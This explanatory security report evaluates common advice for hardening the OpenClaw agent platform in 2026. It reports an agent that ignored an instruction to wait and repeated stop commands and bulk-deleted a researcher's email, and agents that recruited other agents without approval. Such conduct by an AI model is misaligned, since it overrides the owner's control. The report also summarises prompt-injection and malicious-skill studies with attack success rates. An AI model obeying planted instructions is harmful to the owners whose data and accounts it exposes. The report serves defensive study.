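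Some owners may wrongly think their stored keys are encrypted. According to the release notes for OpenClaw 2.0, values in its new Secret Store are not encrypted at rest (while they are on the disk) and depend on file permissions. Yet Learn OpenClaw's *API Keys & Tool Policies* recommends a built-in secrets store that "encrypts keys at rest". The tutorial's command for adding a key is also not one of the four steps for managing secrets (audit, configure, apply and reload) listed in the notes for an earlier version, *npm openclaw 2026.2.26*. The tutorial is right to warn against putting keys in SOUL.md, a file describing the agent's character that people like to share on forums.

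OpenClaw's newer approach is to keep the key away from the model. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes settings entries, called references, that point to a key stored elsewhere. The Secret Store in 2.0 adds a "protected" type of value, which keeps the real key out of the agent's command. The gateway inserts the key only when the request goes to an approved website. This matches a principle in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) that an agent should not have secrets in its context by default.

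The protection covers only encrypted web requests from commands on the gateway's own machine, and only if the program making the request uses the gateway's proxy settings. It doesn't work in containers, so an owner who moves a command into the Docker sandbox loses it for that command. The store also has an "agent-readable" type of credential, which a command can print or send anywhere. And a protected key still works at the approved website, so an agent that can't steal the key to a mail service may still be able to send mail with it. For that reason, the key's own permissions should also be limited.

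Moving keys into references also leaves old copies behind. OpenClaw's maintainers tell owners to treat the move as complete only when they have removed the plaintext keys from four kinds of file and the command "openclaw secrets audit --check" finds nothing. Owners need to check backups separately. Some credentials can't be moved, such as the WhatsApp login, which stays in its own file. For these, the maintainers recommend isolation or a separate program that holds the key.

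### Sharing a gateway

Version 2.0 also lets several people work in the same session, with controls over who can read, suggest changes or take part. Help Net Security reports that the developers do not regard these controls as a security boundary, and the release notes describe the new roles in similar terms.

Giving each person a separate agent on the same gateway doesn't solve this. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, any agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can by default read every other agent's conversations, including those with other people. Putting one agent in the sandbox restricts what that agent can look up, but an agent outside can still read its transcripts. A couple who each want a private assistant could narrow these settings, but for real separation the maintainers advise running two gateways, ideally under different user accounts or on different machines.

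## Advice on prompt injection and asking for approval

Isolation and narrow permissions limit the damage when an agent does the wrong thing. Four other common pieces of advice are meant to prevent the wrong action, whether the cause is a hostile email or a misunderstanding. The verdicts on them apply to OpenClaw in autumn 2026, although most of the experiments behind these verdicts used versions from the spring.

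| Advice item | Threat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write safety rules into the agent's instruction files | The agent does something harmful without asking | Correct if the model still has the rule in its input and follows it |
| Choose a stronger model | Hidden text in an email or web page steers the agent | Correct if "stronger" means that the model resists such attacks in tests |
| Restrict who may message the agent | A stranger gives the agent orders | Correct |
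| Restrict who may message the agent | Hidden text in an email or web page steers the agent | Ineffective |
| Make the agent ask before acting | The agent does something harmful without the owner's consent | Correct if the software enforces the pause and the owner reads the request |

### Instructions and enforced limits

An owner who doesn't want an OpenClaw agent to delete email can write a rule against this in AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads into the model's input at the start of each session. The model usually follows the rule, but nothing checks that it does.

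The owner can instead give the agent an email login that can't delete messages, or set the software to hold each deletion until the owner approves it. These limits apply after the model chooses an action, so they work even if the model has lost the rule or followed instructions in a hostile email.

The two methods usually look the same because the model follows its instructions. An owner can tell them apart by asking whether a forbidden action would succeed if the model tried it. If it would, the protection is only an instruction to the model.

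OpenClaw's built-in defences include both kinds. The software puts markers around text from web pages and attachments to label it as untrusted, but the label helps only if the model acts on it. OpenClaw also deletes certain strings that some self-hosted models would mistake for the start of a system message. It does this before the text reaches the model, so the limit is enforced, though OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page warns that this closes only one specific gap.

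### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. In her account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, she also told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting email in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone over about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued until she ran to her Mac mini and killed its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

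The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she says its size triggered compaction, in which the agent shortens earlier parts of a long conversation to make room for more. She says her instruction disappeared in the process. She was not certain of this explanation. When someone suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something.

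Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were instructions too. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following instructions. Afterwards the agent apologised and added a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. OpenClaw reloads the memory file every session, so a rule there should last longer than one in a chat, but the model can still fail to follow it.

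Samer says in *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera* that the deletion happened during a live demonstration, which doesn't fit Yue's description of watching it from her phone. His advice to use approval gates and a remote way to shut the agent down, and not to rely on instructions alone, is still sound.

### How much do safety rules help?

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested instruction files on a working OpenClaw agent in spring 2026. The agent ran on a Mac mini with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files. The researchers tried to get it to do 12 harmful things, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger or refunding recent customers. They made these requests first without preparation, and then again after planting false memories, altering the files that describe the agent and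 its owner, or installing a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

They tested three defences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the most vulnerable of their four models once they had planted something. The first was a set of safety rules in AGENTS.md, including one to confirm before acting on external systems. The second added facts to the agent's memory, such as that refunds are irreversible. The third was a security skill with a checklist to complete before acting. The table shows how often the harmful action succeeded, averaged over five runs.

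| Defence | Nothing planted | False memories | Altered profile files | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Security checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

Safety rules are therefore worth writing. They halved the success rate of attacks when nothing was planted, but attacks with planted material still succeeded about 60% of the time. AGENTS.md is also among the files the attackers tried to alter, so a successful attack could change the rules.

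The 63.8% in the last row is easy to misquote because it covers only malicious skills, on one model, with the best defence. The same defence cut the other attacks to below 20%. Skills were harder to stop because they can contain code that runs without the model reading it, so the checklist is never applied to it. The checklist also did little unless the agent loaded it at the start of a session, so an owner who installs one and assumes it is working may get almost no benefit.

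In a further test, the researchers told the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and profile files and to wait for the owner's approval. Across four models, this cut the success rate of planting attacks from 87% to 5%. But the agent also stopped making nearly all harmless changes, such as noting a contact's details. An owner available to approve those changes would lose fewer of them but have to answer more requests.

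### Choosing a stronger model

OpenClaw's maintainers call model choice an owner's "first and cheapest layer" of protection against prompt injection. They recommend the latest and best models for any agent that can use tools, and there is evidence that the choice matters. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), Shan, Xin and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models in early 2026. They repeated the tests with an added layer that held risky commands for human approval.

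| Model | Attacks blocked | Attacks blocked with the approval layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Only one scenario involved hidden instructions in a file that the owner had asked the agent to summarise. Claude and Qwen refused to follow them, GPT's behaviour varied, and the other three models carried them out.

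The study is best known for a different number, an average defence rate of 17%. That figure is for three scenarios in which the agent tried to read files outside a designated folder. The average for all 47 scenarios is about 45%, but *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* gives it as 17%. Jin and colleagues also cite a 17% "native defense rate", which they credit to another paper, as evidence that OpenClaw's defences in general are inadequate.

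Even for those three scenarios, the 17% figure is weak evidence about OpenClaw's sandbox. The researchers used an ordinary folder as the boundary and, in the tests without the approval layer, logged attempts to leave it instead of blocking them, so they were measuring how often a model stayed inside the folder when it could have left.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its security. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, published in April 2026, tested six related agents on 205 cases. OpenClaw never completed an attack to send data out when it used GPT-5.4 mini, but did so 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5. The researchers conclude that stronger reasoning does not automatically make an agent safer. Their comparison can't prove this, because the two models come from different companies and differ in more than reasoning, but it does show that an owner can't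 assume a small model is less secure.

The agent software also affects how often attacks succeed. Attacks that spread to other machines succeeded 8% of the time with Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and 67% of the time with the same model in KimiClaw, a related service from the model's maker. A model's test results in one agent may therefore not hold in another.

A good model can also protect only against attacks in the text it reads. In the study by Wang and colleagues, hostile instructions written in a skill's description worked on Claude Opus 4.6 only 3.3% of the time, while harmful code hidden in a skill's scripts worked every time.

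Newer models do much better against hidden instructions. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 scenarios ten times each on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results:

- With most safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
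- With an automatic reviewer checking each action, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic paid for this test and sells the models that did best. Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like these could be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. If repeated attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the effective sample is only the 72 scenarios, and the rate could be as high as about 4%. A newly designed attack can succeed far more often. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past the automatic reviewer with Opus 5 about 80% of the time, as Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

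The results with safeguards off are the closer comparison for an OpenClaw owner who uses one of these models, because the reviewer is part of Claude Code. OpenClaw's own page still lists rates for older models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates include only attacks in which the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so they leave out harmful actions the user could have noticed.

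### Restricting who can send messages

OpenClaw can require new senders to pair, accept only people on a list, accept everyone or ignore all direct messages. OpenClaw Academy's *How to Secure Your OpenClaw Agent* explains unusually well when to accept everyone, advising it only for a public bot with a sandbox, strict tool limits and a written assessment that takes prompt injection into account.

Restricting senders protects the agent from strangers who message it, but not from instructions that strangers put in the emails and web pages it reads. The gateway checks only who sent a request, so it accepts the owner's request to summarize an inbox or a web page without checking who wrote the emails or the page.

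Forwarded messages can carry prompt injection into an approved chat. In *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, a community support thread, an owner traced suspicious instructions to emails that an automatic system was forwarding to the agent through Telegram. The reply warns that hostile text can arrive in logs, attachments and forwarded messages, even from a trusted sender. Datawhale's tutorial is also right that nobody can currently eliminate prompt injection.

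The thread and OpenClaw's maintainers both recommend a separate reader agent with few or no tools, which reads the untrusted material and passes a summary to the main agent. If a hostile email takes control of the reader, the reader can do little. The summary could still carry the hostile instruction to the main agent, so the main agent needs limits too. By default, OpenClaw lets every agent message every other agent, and the maintainers advise restricting this to the pairs that need it.

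### Asking before acting

By default, OpenClaw does not ask before running commands. As of November 2026, its *Exec approvals* page lists the default for commands on the owner's machine as "full" access with asking "off". The manual for version 2026.5.7 calls this "YOLO mode". An owner who tells the agent to ask, but doesn't change the setting, is relying on the agent to follow that instruction.

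In "ask" mode, the software runs commands from a list the owner has approved and holds the rest for approval. If nobody answers, it refuses the command unless the owner has chosen otherwise. This mode might have saved Yue's inbox, because the screenshot she posted shows the agent handling her mail through commands from the Gog skill. It would not have helped if she had approved the whole mail program, since an entry that names only a program also covers deletion. A narrower entry can allow searches and still hold deletions for approval.

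Approval is also a problem for scheduled jobs because no one is there to approve commands, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. Under OpenClaw's default, a job that needs an unapproved command overnight will fail, which gives the owner a reason to loosen the settings.

Approval fatigue is a serious problem even when the owner is there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and did not know what the experiment was measuring. Partway through, one request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

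Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own email. But the decline over a session fits the approval fatigue Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

**Unclear requests** are a separate problem, because an owner might be asked to approve a script by name without knowing what it contains. OpenClaw tries to cancel the run if the file changes after approval. This helps ensure that the approved version is the one that runs, but the owner may still not understand what it does. Shan and colleagues also found that an attacker could split a harmful task into steps that each looked harmless, because their approval layer judged every command separately.

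**Settings that skip approval** are popular because they remove interruptions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A permanent approval can also cover more than the owner realises. In OpenClaw, an unrestricted approval entry for Python can let the agent run almost any Python code. OpenClaw has a stricter setting for code typed directly into a command, but it is off by default.

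Paperclip, a free platform for organising OpenClaw and other agents into a simulated company, shows that an advertised approval step can be missing in practice. Its page *A team of agents* promises that "Agents can't hire new agents without your approval", and a review from WhyOps repeats this as fact. The news site Implicator tested the platform in September 2026. ClawBeat's *How to Lock Down Paperclip Before Your AI Agents Touch Real Work* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that new agents could recruit others until the owner turned on a board-approval setting, and that Claude Code agents started with their permission requests disabled. The summary covers only what went wrong, so it doesn't show how well Paperclip's other controls worked. By the scheme used here, the hiring promise is correct under a condition that the page doesn't state.

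In the same test, a $1 spending cap failed because Paperclip recorded $5 of use as zero. Paperclip's *Budgets* page says that agents using a subscription login record $0, which may explain the failure. Its *Require board approval before spend* guide calls approval the agent's "contract" and says the software can't detect when code is about to spend money. Approval before spending is therefore an instruction to the agent, and the cap is the only limit the software enforces.

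### When approval is worth the trouble

Approval remains useful because some mistakes involve no attacker and no obviously dangerous command. Jin and colleagues cite an audit of OpenClaw in which the agent passed 57% of the tests on prompt injection but none of those on misunderstood intentions. Only the owner knows for certain what they meant, so asking them before an irreversible action can catch errors that a filter would miss.

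People also seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A single request such as "Delete these 300 emails?" is also easier to judge than 15 separate commands.

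Shan and colleagues' approval layer improved the results for all six models by 2 to 17 percentage points. No real owners took part, so the gains show how often the software would have held a command for approval. The study didn't test how often an owner would then have refused it.

Owners can keep approval requests rare by requiring them only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting mail, paying money or writing to new people. OpenClaw has an optional "auto" mode, in which a second model reviews unfamiliar commands and refers uncertain ones to the owner. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* presents this mode as a compromise between constant requests and none. Anthropic's 89% figure is for a different reviewer in a different product, so it doesn't show how well OpenClaw's reviewer works.

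In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

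## Advice on installing agents and add-ons

A firewall or sandbox does little to protect an owner who has installed malware in place of OpenClaw or added a skill that steals the keys they gave the agent. The table lists six common pieces of installation advice and how accurate each is for OpenClaw in autumn 2026. In each case the threat is harmful code or instructions from somebody else.

| Advice item | Verdict | What can still go wrong |
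|---|---|---|
| Install with a one-line command | Correct if the command comes from OpenClaw's real website | The genuine installer may download a compromised component |
| Install only popular skills | No verdict, because the evidence is inconclusive | Thousands of people may have downloaded a harmful skill without examining it |
| Read a skill before installing it | Correct if the owner reads and understands every file | The skill may download something else later |
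| Run a scanner | Correct if the owner doesn't treat a clean result as proof | The scanner may not look for the kind of attack in the skill |
| Write your own skills | Correct if they don't include other people's code | The owner may make a harmful mistake |
| Add a "security" skill | Correct if it is genuine and the agent uses it | It may be malware, or the model may ignore it |

### The one-line command

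The quickest way to install OpenClaw is to paste a command that downloads a script from the project's website and runs it immediately. The script installs OpenClaw and, if necessary, Node, the software OpenClaw runs on, according to OpenClaw's *Installer internals*. The documented command requires an encrypted connection, which prevents somebody on the same Wi-Fi from altering the script as it downloads but doesn't protect an owner who copied the command from the wrong website.

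Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* reports that in February 2026, Bing's AI search gave a fake installer on GitHub as its top suggestion for "OpenClaw Windows". People who followed the instructions there installed programs that steal passwords and files. The source code in the repository was mostly legitimate code from a Cloudflare project, unrelated to the program people downloaded, so anyone who checked it would have been wrongly reassured.

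Several similar cases followed. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a copy of the OpenClaw website, found in March, with instructions for visitors to paste a harmful command into their computers. In May, Netskope's *OpenClaw's Hologram* (2026) reported another fake installer, which automated testing systems had failed to detect. Push Security found that attackers had cloned Claude Code's installation page and replaced the installation command.

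Using a package manager instead of the command doesn't avoid the problem. OSV's *Malicious code in @shadanai/openclaw (npm)* (2026) describes an imitation OpenClaw package that, when installed, opens the gateway to the local network and disables device authentication.

Intel 471 advises organisations to teach people to be suspicious of websites that ask them to paste in commands. OpenClaw's real website also does this, so the owner has to check where the command came from and which address it contacts. Typing the project's address into a browser is safer than following an advertisement, a search result or a link in a tutorial.

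A cautious owner can also download the script and read it before running it. But it had 1,416 lines in January, according to a review on a developer's site, *OpenClaw* (2026), and it installs components that the owner would have to check separately. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* gives the example of Axios, a JavaScript component. Someone used its maintainer's stolen publishing login to release a malicious version, which affected OpenClaw installations. The installer's "verify" option checks the version number and whether the gateway is working, so it wouldn't reveal a malicious component.

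### Instructions as a means of attack

A skill can do harm without malicious code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last step is to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The agent may do this because it treats the skill's text as instructions for the job.

Instructions can also mislead the owner. In early 2026 the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills looked like ordinary tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, but their setup steps had the user first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. Many legitimate skills also require extra software, so this step didn't look strange.

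Koi's count rose to 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* gives a total of at least 1,184, apparently including skills that ClawHub had already removed.

Some safety guides describe the danger incorrectly. Tenten's *Skills Safety Guide* presents ClawHavoc as a single skill published in November 2025. Kunpeng's *Manage Skills Supply Chain and Install Only Officially Maintained Built-in Skills* calls unofficial copies of ClawHub the main source of malicious skills, although the ClawHavoc skills were on ClawHub itself. Users who followed the Kunpeng guide's advice to use only built-in skills would still have avoided them.

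Letting the agent find a skill is also risky. Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that an agent asked to install a skill by name may fetch a fake one.

### Popularity and reading

The *Safe Skill Installation Guide* tells owners to check a skill's stars, community feedback and version history. These show that other people have used the skill, but not that any of them examined it. Rotifer, which makes a skill scanner, reports that ClawHub's most downloaded skill had about 311,000 downloads before its removal from the listings. Requiring a minimum number of downloads might still exclude many newly uploaded fakes. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often popular and obscure skills are malicious.

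Reading a skill is usually practical. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of ClawHub from 31 May. Among skills that had passed the registry's review, the median instruction file was just under 4,000 characters, or less than two pages. Only about 10% of all skills in the snapshot contained code files. A reader who knew about ClawHavoc would have had a good chance of noticing its demand to install a separate program.

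Code is harder to check. Koi found two skills that appeared to do what they promised but had a harmful command buried among hundreds of lines of working code. Users also can't tell from reading a skill what it will download later. Unit 42 found a financial-advice skill that fetched its product recommendations, with paid referral links, from its publisher's website, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill.

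### Why scanners disagree

ClawHub scans the skills it lists. Koc and colleagues compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 of those skills. The researchers work for OpenClaw and Nvidia, and Nvidia makes one of the scanners, SkillSpector.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | What it mainly looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | Known malware and suspicious web addresses | Instructions that give the agent too much power |
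| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | Risky patterns in code and text | Whether the skill has a good reason for them |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | Risky instructions and excessive permissions | Known malware and what the skill does when it runs |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 81.9% had a flag from only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, which is 1.3% of the flagged skills and 0.69% of all skills in the study.

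The guide for non-technical users describes the first figure as the share of skills "flagged as malicious", but most of the flags were milder. A scanner's result counted if it was "suspicious" or "malicious", and SkillSpector's flags are warnings about risk. ClawHub's final review classified only 206 skills as malicious.

SkillSpector's high number of flags also explains much of the 81.9%. The other two scanners together raised 9,659 flags. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all the same skills, it would still have been the only scanner to flag at least 23,197 of its 32,856, or 71%. But the other two also flagged mostly different skills from each other, despite flagging similar numbers. They had 586 in common, compared with about 343 if each had flagged skills at random.

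The scanners look for different things, so none of this shows which one is right. For example, one skill copies the owner's meeting notes to local files using a login already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while ClawHub's review passed it. Both results are reasonable, since the skill has access to sensitive data but uses it openly for its stated purpose. A flag from just one scanner may therefore be a false alarm or the only warning of a real attack.

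The final review can't settle the question either, because it is done by a language model whose input includes the scanners' results. Of the 206 skills it classified as malicious, 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. Koc and colleagues did not publish human-checked verdicts to compare with these results, so their study measures agreement, not accuracy.

### How much scanners miss

To measure accuracy, researchers need skills already known to be harmful or harmless. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) used 78 confirmed malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. In that study, ClawScan, ClawHub's automatic review, missed eight of nine skills that could plant false information in an agent's memory. The often-quoted finding that some methods miss up to 89% of malicious skills comes from this one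 small category.

Of the 78 malicious skills, ClawScan missed 49 (63%) and VirusTotal missed 63 (81%). VirusTotal missed all 19 prompt-injection skills, which is unsurprising for a service built to recognise malware. The researchers' own tool caught all 78. But when they changed the language model behind it, the share of skills it flagged ranged from 35% to 95%, so a good result with one model may not carry over to another.

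Yang and colleagues ran a larger test on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of which other researchers had built for testing. The best of six scanners, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's rule-based engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The scanners generally did worse on skills from real registries than on those built for testing.

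Normal behaviour caused many false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Another flagged the official installation command for a programming tool because somebody might compromise the download. Scanners also let through attacks they had partly detected, because they rated them as too minor to block or dismissed them in a later check.

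Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious (an invented figure) and a scanner performs as well as skill-vetter did in the test:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 93 | 7 |
| Harmless skills | 624 | 9,276 |

Of the 717 flagged skills, 93 (13%) are malicious. A clean result is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,300. A clean result from a scanner that catches only 7.4% of malicious skills would hardly change that chance.

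Frequent warnings can also wear owners down, as frequent approval requests do. SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues looked up. Following this advice would rule out nearly half of these skills, and owners who get used to ignoring it may also ignore an accurate warning.

### Writing skills and adding security skills

An owner who writes a skill avoids the risk of a malicious publisher, but the skill can still do damage. A home-made skill for tidying folders could delete the wrong folder. Yang and colleagues have a separate category, "risky", for skills that are written with honest intentions but could behave harmfully. Many owners will ask the agent to write the skill, and they should check whether it has added anybody else's code.

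Security skills need the same checks as any other skill, since they run with the agent's permissions. By mid-February, Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi's own security skill, Clawdex, compares skills with a list of known malicious ones. This is useful against old threats, but it can't detect a new one until Koi adds it to the list.

Skill-vetter is itself a skill, a set of instructions an agent follows to review other skills. In the test, Claude Code reviewed skills with web access and code execution turned off. An agent with its usual permissions could follow a hostile skill's instructions instead of reviewing them. Here too, the results depended on the model, and with GPT-5.4, skill-vetter wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless skills.

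Other security skills, such as Aegis4All, also give the agent rules to follow. Like the security checklist that Wang and colleagues tested, they may do little against harmful code in another skill.

### What a careful owner can do

A publisher's history is worth checking. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that in early 2026 any GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, and it traces the 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. An established publisher is a better sign, provided the agent's owner checks the exact name. Koi found 29 malicious skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own tool.

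A trustworthy publisher can still release a risky skill. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill that controls Roku televisions, and ClawHub marked it as suspicious. According to Koc and colleagues, the skill was genuine, but it could also receive commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

Owners can also pin a skill to one release, so that an update can't replace the version they have read. For a skill from GitHub, they should pin a specific commit (a saved state of the code), because the contents of a branch can change. *SkillLifeBench* (2026) recommends checking that the agent actually runs the chosen version. Pinning doesn't freeze anything the skill fetches from a website. It also holds back security fixes, so owners need to review new versions from time to time. They still need to update OpenClaw itself promptly.

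Limiting what a skill can access still helps when the other checks fail. Hossain and colleagues tested a skill called "update", which VirusTotal and ClawHub had marked as suspicious. When they asked a sandboxed agent a routine question about software versions, it used the skill without asking for confirmation and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed because the agent didn't have administrator rights.

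## Outdated, copied and overconfident guides

Advice to update OpenClaw is correct, but it often comes with a version number that soon goes out of date. In early 2026 the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* listed 2026.1.29 as the release fixing the flaw that leaked the gateway's login token. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 security vulnerabilities resolved in AI assistant OpenClaw* told owners to install 2026.2.14 or later. A newsletter, SOUL.md's *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026), announced on 12 March that 2026.3.11 fixed a flaw affecting some gateways behind a reverse proxy.

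All three were right about the flaws they covered. But owners who stopped at either of the first two versions were still open to ClawJacked, the password-guessing attack that OpenClaw fixed in 2026.2.26. Those who stopped at the third still had the Android app's unencrypted connections, which OpenClaw fixed in 2026.4.2. Continuing to update matters more than reaching any of these minimum versions.

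### Names, settings and releases

An owner who searches only for "OpenClaw" may miss a warning that still applies but uses the product's original name, Clawdbot. SecurityWeek lists all three of the product's names. BeyondMachines notes that the flaws it covers affect packages under both the original name and the current one.

Guides that use a project's old name can also be dangerous. The GitHub user centminmod reports in *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)* that scammers took over the project's old Clawdbot account name within seconds of the name change. A tutorial that still links to that account sends readers to an impostor, although the link was correct when the author added it.

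Guides also go out of date when default settings change. Stanislav Fort writes in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that OpenClaw switched from accepting everyone's messages to pairing in January 2026. A guide written before the switch was right to put pairing near the top of its list, but someone installing OpenClaw today would already have it. The default binding in containers, by contrast, widened that spring, so a guide that reassured readers about it could become wrong.

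Part of a guide can become outdated while the rest stays current. centminmod's guide combines an introduction for beginners with a log of changes to OpenClaw's code. In the version of 7 February 2026, the questions and answers included an instruction to open the control page with a web address containing the gateway's token after "?token=". According to the log further down the same page, OpenClaw had already removed this method in favour of a safer form of link, because web addresses end up in server logs and browser histories. The instruction therefore counts as out of date under the scoring scheme used here.

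The log also shows how hard it is to keep up, with 24 security-relevant changes listed for 6 February alone. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral* (2026) reports that the project had more than 80,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, by 26 August, which is roughly 270 to 300 a day since November 2025. Few of them would affect a hardening guide, but its author has to follow the project to know which ones do.

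Some authors revisit what they wrote. In *OpenClaw security update*, jcmunera returned to a warning he had published 16 days earlier. Since then, OpenClaw had fixed more than 40 vulnerabilities and arranged for VirusTotal to scan skills. He separated what had improved from what he still considered "broken by design". The first article was accurate when written, but anyone who read only that article would have had an outdated picture of the software.

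Even the advice to "install the latest version" can be unclear. In August, the release page *openclaw 2026.2.24* (2026) listed 2026.8.1-beta.1, 2026.6.34 and 2026.7.2-beta.7 together as the latest releases. An owner who chose the highest number would have installed a test version.

New releases can also break a working agent. OpenClaw's blog has a post about a "rough week" around versions 2026.4.24 and 2026.4.29, and another about why its updates were hard to get right. The project has since added a long-lived release channel for people who depend on their agent. Owners who have had a bad update may reasonably prefer that channel, but a guide that only recommends updating won't help them choose between channels.

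### The Trail of Bits audit

In 2026 the security consultancy Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the company's engineers work with open-source maintainers and use AI models to search for flaws. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects. The models also produce plausible false alarms, so people have to check the results.

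OpenClaw published its report on the audit in September. The figures come from ClawBeat's AI-generated summary of that report, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. OpenClaw released the fixes in version 2026.8.1 (also known as 2.0) and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33. According to the summary, the project repaired all "actionable" issues, which may not mean all 24.

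These were faults in the program that a checklist written in June could not have covered. An owner could have followed every item and still needed the update.

Some of the causes also affect how well ordinary advice works. Permissions did not always carry over when an agent handled a request in several steps, and the software could check one thing and then act on another. The auditors also concluded that OpenClaw must recheck permissions during long tasks, so that withdrawing someone's access also stops work already under way for that person. Before the fixes, "remove anyone you no longer trust" may therefore have been incomplete advice, and it would have been safer to stop the agent's current tasks as well.

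The audit is good evidence that OpenClaw had these flaws, but weaker evidence of how many remain. The programme was OpenAI's, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also gives the OpenClaw Foundation financial and technical support. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a guide that cites the audit as proof of safety would overstate the evidence, especially as the code has changed a lot since.

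### How errors spread

Sources give different dates even for OpenClaw's launch. GitHub and the research literature give November 2025, but one Cloud Security Alliance draft gives 2024 and another gives January 2026. The January date may come from confusing the launch with the project's renaming. The 2024 date is more misleading because it makes the software look more than twice as old as it is, and people reasonably expect older software to have had more of its faults fixed.

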